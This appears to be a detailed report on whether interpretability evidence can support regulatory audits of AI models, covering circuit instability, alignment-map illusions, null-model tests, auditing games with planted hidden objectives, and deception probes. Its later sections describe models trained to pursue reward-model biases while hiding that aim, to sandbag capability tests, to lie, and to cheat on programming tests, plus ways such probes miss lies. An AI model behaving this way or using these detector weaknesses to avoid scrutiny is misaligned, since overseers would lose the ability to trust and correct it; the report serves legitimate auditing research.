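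Two further checks support the same conclusion. When the researchers moved hidden states around the plane the map had found, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the diagonal at right angles to it controlled the answer. For ordinary number agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The researchers also removed the plane from the model, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Removing a variable the model needed for carrying should have lowered accuracy much more, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

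These results show that a score above 95% on held-out sums was not enough to establish the mechanism, even though the map was nearly linear and the model does the task. The model might still have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

Stricter held-out data might not have helped. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map to make the subject of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. The test sentences shared no words with the training sentences, yet swaps between food and entertainment still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The flexible map had failed on new names when the model was untrained. But a parasite feature uses directions that the trained model has, and these carry over to new words.

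### The dispute over subspace illusions

Researchers have argued about a narrower form of this problem for some years. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes "interpretability illusions", which also involve two directions. The first separates the inputs, but later layers do not use it. The second affects the output but is dormant in normal use. A swap along a direction between the two carries information from the first into the second and changes the output through a path that the network does not ordinarily use. Makelov and colleagues considered this result unfaithful because it relies on activity that later layers do not use.

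Wu and colleagues replied the same year. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that a true representation can also lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap may involve ignored activity without being wrong. They also suggested that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that the verdict depends on the definition of causality used. Atticus Geiger, first author on the distributed alignment search paper, co-authored papers on both sides of the exchange.

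*Parasite Features* treats the illusions described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. In these features, the separating direction may serve some other purpose in the network, and the steering direction may be active in normal use. The swapped state can even be common in the network, though not on these inputs. An auditor who screened for unusual activations might therefore find nothing wrong.

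This answers part of Wu and colleagues' objection, because the charge now depends on the claim that the two directions are causally unrelated rather than on ignored activity. The paper says that "causally unrelated" is hard to define, but offers two conditions that should usually be sufficient. Either the concepts are independent in the subject matter, as gender and verb number are in English, or movement along one direction does not affect the boundary set by the other. An auditor can apply the first condition to grammar or arithmetic, where people know what depends on what. Nobody yet knows this for a property such as deception, so the auditor would have to rely on the second, geometric condition alone.

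### What a threshold would have to fix

If a rule required only "interchange accuracy of at least 90%", the result would depend on how the auditor measured it. For the third layer of a small network on the hierarchical equality task, an auditor using a rotation would report about 50% and fail it, while an auditor using a flexible map would report nearly 100% and pass it, so the rule would not be a reliable criterion under ISAE 3000.

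The regulator would therefore have to specify the class of maps, including its size and the number of coordinates reserved for each variable. Rotations are the most defensible default because they give the search the least freedom. Some networks that use the claimed algorithm will still fail, and their providers would need another way to make their case. A provider should not be able to switch to a more flexible map after seeing a low score, at least not without meeting a higher standard of proof.

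The set of interventions matters just as much. If the algorithm predicts an unchanged output for 90% of the pairs, a swap with no effect scores 90% on a network that solves the task. The rule would have to state the share of pairs in which the output should change, and require separate scores for the pairs where it should change and the pairs where it should not, along with ordinary accuracy. The rule should also state which layers and variables to test, because a provider allowed to search every layer and report the best one will find higher scores by luck.

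Held-out data should differ from the training data in whatever the map could memorise, such as names, topics or number ranges, and not only in exact wording. The auditor should choose this data and keep it from the provider until the map is final. This also prevents the provider from reporting scores on training data, a practice Geiger and colleagues used for research purposes.

The control needs two parts. The first is to run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on an untrained network of the same design, which shows how much of the score the map can produce without any learned structure. If the provider reports its best run out of ten, the control should also be the best of ten. But an untrained network may lack the tidy clusters that parasite features depend on, so the auditor should also test deliberately absurd algorithms on the real model, as the researchers did with the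 carry worth 7. The pass mark would apply to the margin over whichever control scores higher. In the addition experiment, a sensible carry variable with a perfect score would have beaten the weakest absurd one by at most 3.4 points. The auditor would also have to keep the absurd algorithms secret, since a developer who knew the whole test could train a network to pass it.

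## Whether two analysts reach the same account of one model

ISAE 3000 calls for different practitioners to reach consistent results, but interpretability researchers do not always do so. Lan and colleagues describe two teams, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that published contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network, both in peer-reviewed papers. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each account was partly correct, but the two were not comparable because the teams had used different experimental methods. A regulator who had to rely on one of the first two papers would have had no good way to choose between them.

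One case cannot show how often auditors would disagree. Mahale measured this by analysing one model thousands of times under different settings and counting how often the conclusion changed.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

The model was GPT-2 small and the task was the Mary-and-John one, which researchers call indirect object identification. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, together with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. An analyst who searches for a circuit has to make seven choices:

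1. the quantity that the search uses to rank connections (seven options)
2. how to switch off the rest of the network, for example by replacing its activations with zeros or averages (seven options)
3. which altered prompts supply the replacement values (four options, though two of the seven replacement methods do not use altered prompts)
4. the metric that scores the circuit (four options)
5. the threshold that the score must reach (three options)
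6. the wording of the prompts (two options)
7. the random seed, which decides which prompts enter the sample (five options)

Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. The options combine into 7 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven ranking options crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results come from the remaining 7,561.

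### From a circuit to a filed statement

Two circuits can differ in a few connections and still support the same sentence in a provider's technical documentation. Mahale therefore wrote a program that converts each circuit into the kind of structured statement that Annex IV might call for. The main version, meant for human overseers, records whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements. The program follows fixed rules because using a language model to write the statements would have added variation.

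Mahale then calculated two numbers. The **flip rate** is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *n*_c is the number of specifications that lead to statement *c*, and *N* is the total. The **modal share** is the share of specifications that lead to the commonest statement:

*π** = max(*n*_c) / *N*

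Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five attribute a behaviour to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 28 agree (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1), so the flip rate is 62/90, or about 69%. The modal share is 50%.

Mahale's rule, part of a proposed filing procedure, is that a provider may file a statement only if

*π** ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the share of dissenting specifications that the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. This is less strict than it sounds. If 80% of a large set of specifications lead to one statement and the other 20% lead to another, two specifications picked at random still disagree 32% of the time.

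The rule also measures only agreement, so a statement can have a modal share of 100% and still be wrong if all the specifications share a flaw.

### How often the statement changed

The flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. The maximum with nine statements is about 89%. Mahale had decided in advance that the evidence would count as unstable if the rate was above 20%.

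The most common statement, that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers, had a modal share of 41.1%. The second most common, that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers, had 28.5%. Neither is close to the 80% required at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. A provider who ran every specification could defend either of these contradictory accounts.

Simpler statements did not solve the problem. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision, which focuses on the part of the input that mattered most. Even in its coarsest form, which has only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs disagreed. The modal share was 72.9%, closer to the requirement but still too low.

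A regulator might try to fix this by standardising one of the seven choices. The table shows how often pairs of specifications disagreed when they used the same option for one choice and the other six could vary. The last row is a separate check on circuit size.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
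| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Ranking quantity | 70.2% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

The metric has the largest effect on whether the statements agree, but fixing it still leaves nearly six pairs in ten in disagreement. Yet the metric explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of replacement method and altered prompts explained 79%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the replacement method and leave the statements almost as unstable as before.

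### What lies behind the 27%

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is still above the 20% threshold, but it averages two groups: the 2,492 circuits with ten connections, where 45% of pairs disagreed, and the 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections, where no pairs disagreed.

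The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring. A circuit of 10,000 connections contains almost a third of the network, and random selections of that size also always produced the same statement. A provider could therefore reach a modal share of 100% by filing circuits so large that the statement carries no information. The filing rule would also need a limit on size or a comparison with random circuits.

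Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% (here with size still in the statement), against 42.3% for random ones, so the search methods do find something. Without holding size fixed, the order reverses, to 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones, but only because large random circuits touch every component and so always lead to the same statement.

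The connections varied even more than the statements. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair in Mahale's study had an index of 4%. The mean was 14%, about 45 times the value expected by chance for circuits of 200 connections.

The 73.2% figure should not be read as the probability that two real auditors would disagree, because the grid gives every combination of settings equal weight, while auditors with similar training would probably favour a few familiar ones. Discarding specifications also changed each metric's share of the circuits. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed, lost only 0.3% of its specifications, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, lost 78%. Comprehensiveness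 therefore supplied 52% of the circuits instead of the intended 25%.

Mahale describes the flip rate as a lower bound because the software library lacks some defensible methods. This does not follow, since the missing methods might mostly agree with the most common statement.

The study covers only one model and one task, which is its largest gap. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, with three random seeds instead of five and the criteria for success fixed in advance. As of 12 August 2026, the replication had not been run. Larger models have more components and layers, and Mahale does not predict whether the added size would raise or lower the flip rate.

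### Faithfulness depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour, also depends on analytic choices. An auditor faced with two circuits therefore may not be able to choose between them by comparing their scores.

They examined a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which its discoverers had assembled by hand. To score such a circuit, a researcher disables everything outside it and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name survives:

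faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

A circuit scores above 100% if its output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, and below 0% if its output favors the wrong name.

The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%. They had disabled whole components by replacing their activations with averages, and had treated each word position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Disabling individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, while disabling components at every word position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The discoverers had defined their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, so disabling connections at those positions is arguably the fairest test.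 That test gave a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's score can also depend on whether analysts average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the real circuit when they calculated the percentages first, and a few single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which would matter to an auditor who wanted to know how the model handled one person's case.

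Some of this variation arises because different tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small network, so researchers already know how the network works. In one of these networks, one connection carries only the positions of the symbols in the input, which are the same for every input. If the researcher replaces its activations with zeros, the position information disappears and the network fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher uses activations from another input instead, the position information stays the same and the connection seems unnecessary. Both circuits are correct, but the second leaves out position tracking because its test holds the position information constant.

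When Miller and colleagues matched the replacement method to the question, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered the known circuits perfectly. So analysts can agree if they first settle what the circuit should explain. It is less clear how much this helps with trained models. In Mahale's study, fixing the replacement method reduced the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%.

### Noise in the estimates

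Two analysts can also disagree because they used different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which would change somewhat with a different sample. They first calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, so a connection that matters a great deal for one prompt may matter much less for another.

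Exact patching also takes a lot of compute because it runs the model twice for every connection and prompt. Testing 32,491 connections on 1,000 prompts would require about 65 million runs, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects from gradients (the rates at which the output changes as activations change). With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

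Méloux and colleagues then tested how much this noise affects the final circuit. They used the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. They repeated the whole search on 100 such datasets for each combination of three models and three tasks. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with an index of about 0.8 in both cases.

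This need not conflict with Mahale's finding that the random seed, which also selects the prompts, hardly affects the flip rate. Mahale's statements include only layers and size, so many connections can change without changing the statement. The other six choices also still varied between the specifications Mahale compared, so fixing the seed could not remove much disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings. In one comparison, on the Mary-and-John task with a small Llama model, two settings produced circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one. Both circuits were bad, since each gave a different output from the full model on 69% of prompts. The comparison shows that defensible settings can produce bad circuits, but it is weaker evidence about whether good circuits agree.

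Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. The circuits in their own experiments averaged well below 0.8.

### When more data cannot help

An auditor can reduce sampling noise with more prompts and better approximations. But if several explanations fit the model equally well, the auditor cannot choose between them even with unlimited data of the same type. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues say the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

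*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X* that is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals *X*. If a researcher disables either component by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right output. The circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out only {*A*, *B*}, and no general preference for simplicity can choose between {*A*} and {*B*} because the two components are interchangeable.

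A better intervention can separate the rival explanations. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {*B*} leaves out *A* and predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 while *X* is 0 rules out {*A*} in the same way, so only {*A*, *B*} remains. Both tests are interchange interventions, which gives interchange accuracy an advantage over ordinary faithfulness scores. The researcher knows which component to change in this network, but finding the right interventions in a large network with many backup paths is an unsolved problem.

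The paper also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks in which many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers required both faithfulness and minimality. A provider in this position would have to file all the surviving explanations or state only what they have in common.

### Different circuits, one computation

Disagreement about circuits matters less if the circuits all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this can happen in language models.

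In the main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, part of which then repeats, and it must copy the word that continues the repetition. The researchers built separate datasets from rarer and more common words, along with a control set that mixed words according to their natural frequency. They searched for circuits three times on each of the five datasets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

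The circuits looked different, and in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, even those from the same frequency group had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39. Someone who compared only the connections might have concluded that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the connections found in only one dataset's circuits to the core shared by all five datasets. On average, these connections improved performance on the other datasets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own dataset. A somewhat larger core, of connections shared by most datasets, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions also showed that the model's internal states for rare and common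 words could replace one another.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. They confirmed that the networks used different components for each rule, and the same procedure detected the difference. The main result also held in a smaller study of choosing between "is" and "are".

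However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the more common words scored only 72% on the rarer ones, while circuits from the rarer words scored 92% on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rarer words having larger circuits.

If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate would mostly measure which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to return. Mahale's answer is to check whether the circuits get the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

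*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, given how often each circuit was right. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore about 0.006/0.403, or 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

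That conclusion is sound for the whole collection, but many of the circuits in it are poor. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. Circuits that are right about half the time have barely captured the behaviour, so there is little reason to expect them to succeed on the same prompts, and a careful auditor would reject them anyway. At the high end of the accuracy range, circuits agreed on up to 92% of prompts. Kappa was still below 0.05 there, but when errors are rare, a low kappa mostly means that the few errors fall on different prompts. It does not show that the circuits reach their correct answers in different ways.

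Bayat Makou and colleagues had stricter quality control. Every circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own dataset. They also used a slower search that removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, while Mahale used gradient-based approximations. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, one of those approximations recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for the slower search at the same circuit size. GPT-2 small has slightly fewer parameters than that, so the gap may not apply to it. Still, Mahale's flip rate might be much lower if the study included only circuits that passed a demanding accuracy test.

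Some statements would still be unsafe to file even with better circuits. If many circuits carry out the same computation, "the model copies the word that followed last time" may be a stable claim even when "the behaviour comes from the early layers" is not. For claims about location, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This is practical for a small model, but their 75 circuits and the related checks already took about 736 hours of GPU time.

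### The dead salmon test

Analysts can also agree on an explanation and all be wrong if their method would have found something in any network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some brain regions appeared to respond to the photographs because the researchers had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce.

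*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking for the equivalent problem in neural networks with null models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the method and a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the score, *T*_obs.
3. Create *B* null models, for example by giving networks of the same design random weights.
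4. Repeat the entire analysis on each null model, including any search or training, and record each score.
5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained model, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of null scores ≥ *T*_obs) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that a score this high would be unusual if the null model were true. Suppose a trained model has an interchange accuracy of 92%, and 20 untrained networks all score lower. Then *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional 5% threshold. If one of the untrained networks had scored 93%, *p* would be 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the threshold.

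The number of null models limits how small *p* can be. With a single untrained network, *p* cannot fall below one half, however large the difference in scores. An auditor who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for the repeated tests would need at least 239 null models to reach the stricter threshold.

The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model, using 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. An auditor who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the model with a representation of sentiment that its training might not have produced. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only at the middle layers.

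A random network can score well because much of the information is already in the words. A probe can still detect "wonderful" and "terrible" after they pass through random layers. A failed test therefore means that the probe's score is not good evidence that training added the information, though the trained model may still contain it.

Comparisons with different null models therefore test different things. In a test of whether Pythia-160m represents the locations of places, the researchers randomised the later layers but kept the trained word representations. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from those representations alone. By the end of the network, this had fallen to about 38% with the random layers but risen slightly with the trained ones. The final trained layers clearly outperformed the null model, so training had helped, but much less than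 a comparison with guessing would suggest.

For a circuit, the auditor can instead leave the trained model unchanged and compare the circuit with random sets of connections. All 75 circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study outperformed 100 random sets of the same size, which by the formula gives *p* = 1/101 for each. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out more demanding tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, those built into a model by hand fully met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

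Tests of this type cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. In the network with two copies of *X*, the circuits {*A*} and {*B*} have the same faithfulness score, so they would get the same *p*-value against any given set of null scores.

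## Tests on models whose hidden properties are known

To count a method's mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers. They can get them by having a red team plant a property in a model, such as a bias towards one country in policy discussions, and having a blue team look for it without being told what it is. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The blue team scores a hit if it finds the property and a miss if it does not. If the red team includes some harmless models, the blue team can also raise false alarms. With enough models, these counts give an estimate of *m*, the miss rate, which determines how strongly a clean reading supports the conclusion that the property is absent.

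### One model and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this type in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score another model's answers during training, and their biases can lead them to give high scores to answers that serve the user badly. They also trained Haiku not to confess its objective. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rate the evidence that Haiku had this objective among the strongest in the literature, because its behaviour extended to reward-model biases that were left out of its training.

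Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features that a person can try to label. The autoencoder was only one of several techniques the teams used. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for mechanistic evidence, comparing teams that had interpretability tools with a team that had no access to the data.

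Those teams differed in two ways, and the data alone could have revealed the objective. A team that can search the training documents may find a description of the planted behaviour without examining any activations. Prompts can also bring out some of this material. In a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced, the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and that message may contain things the model learned to hide when answering.

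To measure what the internals contributed, Marks and colleagues would have needed some teams with the internals but no data and others with the data but no internals, ideally several of each. Three successes out of four on a single model are not enough to determine that contribution.

The game also had no harmless models, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Its red team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on capability tests, and gave the harmless ones distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team misjudged most of the models, even after the rules allowed it to retrain them. Deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also reacted to the double negatives. The most useful technique was training each model on a single correct answer, which restored the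 full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

### An automated game with 56 models

People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that starts each investigation from scratch. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations. They made four versions of each behaviour by planting it through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then using either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

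The agent could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups. Twelve also gave it one other tool, and none gave it the training data, so comparing the set-ups shows what each tool adds. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every model and set-up, more than 11,000 in all.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools used only the target model's responses, not its internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned the target's responses to the agent. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time when the prompts made the target continue raw text, 53.2% when they made it write the user's messages, and 51.6% when they made it continue an answer from a forced opening. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

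Tools that read or alter activations had mixed results:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | About 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

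In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a planted hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16 by chatting. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool.

That tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% with the milder training against confession. Such models will apparently continue similar documents when given the chance. The user-message tool worked similarly on a model biased in favour of Anthropic researchers, which invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Much of the success without access to model internals therefore came from recovering traces of the training data, as a team with the data itself might have done in the earlier game.

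Internal tools scored low partly because of the agent using them. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

None of these percentages is an error rate for an audit. An auditor who made ten different accusations would not get credit for the one that was true. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so there were no harmless models on which to count false alarms. Cooney and colleagues did question the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four of the planted behaviours, and its answers falsely confirmed the behaviour in 17.5–20% of cases, which hints at how common false alarms might be.

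### Checking a method against a known circuit

A claim about a circuit requires finding the components that produce a behaviour, not just naming the behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that look for these components, with four tasks and five models. Nobody knows the true circuits in four of the models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. The researchers trained the fifth model to perform the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had chosen, so they could compare the circuit each method proposed with the true one.

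Mueller and colleagues scored this comparison by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The best method reached 0.81. Exact activation patching scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings, although on GPT-2 small it had produced the circuits that came closest to the full model's behaviour. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and one specially built model is not much evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a circuit is correct because it closely reproduces the model's behaviour.

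The other half of the benchmark uses interchange accuracy. For two-digit addition, it tests the same carry variable that Sutter and colleagues examined in *Parasite Features*. Rotations reached 65% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 54% across layers. In a later contest based on the benchmark, entrants improved substantially by using non-linear methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether they found better methods or only more permissive alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues' slightly more flexible maps scored above 95% on this task for both sensible and absurd carry variables.

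### The deception probe behind the 95–99% figures

The detection rates that Seth and Sankarapu quote, along with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). The researchers showed a model true statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with one to be dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then applied the probe to scenarios in which the model had a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on inside information and must answer to a manager.

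Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study and found an error in how the threshold was set. To hold false alarms to 1%, a researcher should average the probe's scores over each ordinary response and set the threshold so that 1% of the averages exceed it. The released code instead set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, the word fragments a model processes, across all the responses. With the correct calculation, detection on one role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and more than 1% of ordinary responses would have exceeded it. The error does not affect the AUROC figures, which do not depend on the threshold.

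Even if the 1% false-positive rate is correct, it applies only to the responses used to set it. Cooney and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Honest answers about fraud, or honest answers full of double negatives, might set off the probe much more often.

Later work also tested whether the probe transfers to new settings. It held up reasonably well on lies that a prompt told the model to tell, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across 31 models, and tended to do better on more capable models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.) Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to lie without such a prompt. One type, for example, assumed that the user was a woman, chose French word endings accordingly, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The probe's median balanced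 accuracy on the 13 models was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies on the original models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some signal remained, but the threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers.

The probe also performed at chance when Cooney and colleagues put the same gender secret into a prompt, so training the lie into the model was not the only cause of its failure. A language model that read the subject model's written reasoning scored much higher on the models trained to lie, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

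von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes like this one detect. They asked models to adopt personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and compared their false answers with the true answers of the normal assistant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.862. But the persona prompt appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the score fell to 0.438. A version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on role-play scenarios fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

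The probe's training data had the same flaw, because the instruction always differed between honest and dishonest examples. Another test suggests that the probe had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. In one question, the researchers asked the model to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this, the AUROC was 0.170, so the probe usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

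A defender of the probe could reply that a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request is not deceiving anyone. This is a fair reason not to call these answers lies, though role-play was also part of the evidence in the probe's favour. The objection does not explain the result with the brackets.

All eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one such test. A new probe, trained on data designed to remove these shortcuts, passed all the tests and scored 0.976 in the shared-prompt test. There may be other shortcuts, however. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored nearly perfectly on the three tests for known shortcuts but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, particularly when a reader could not spot the lie from the transcript, which is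 when an auditor would most need a probe.

### What an alarm is worth

Even if the original figures held everywhere, most alarms would still be false when deception is rare, and a general formula shows how the share varies between detectors. If *d* is the share of bad cases that a detector catches, *f* the share of good cases that it flags, and *b* the share of all cases that are bad, then

share of alarms that are true = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

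If a test detects 95% of bad cases, raises false alarms on 1% of the others, and one case in 1,000 is bad, then about 9% of its alarms are true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at such strict thresholds, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no regulator would accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detects falsified work by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The table applies the formula to each pair of rates, again assuming one bad case in 1,000.

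| Source of the rates | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the original claim | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
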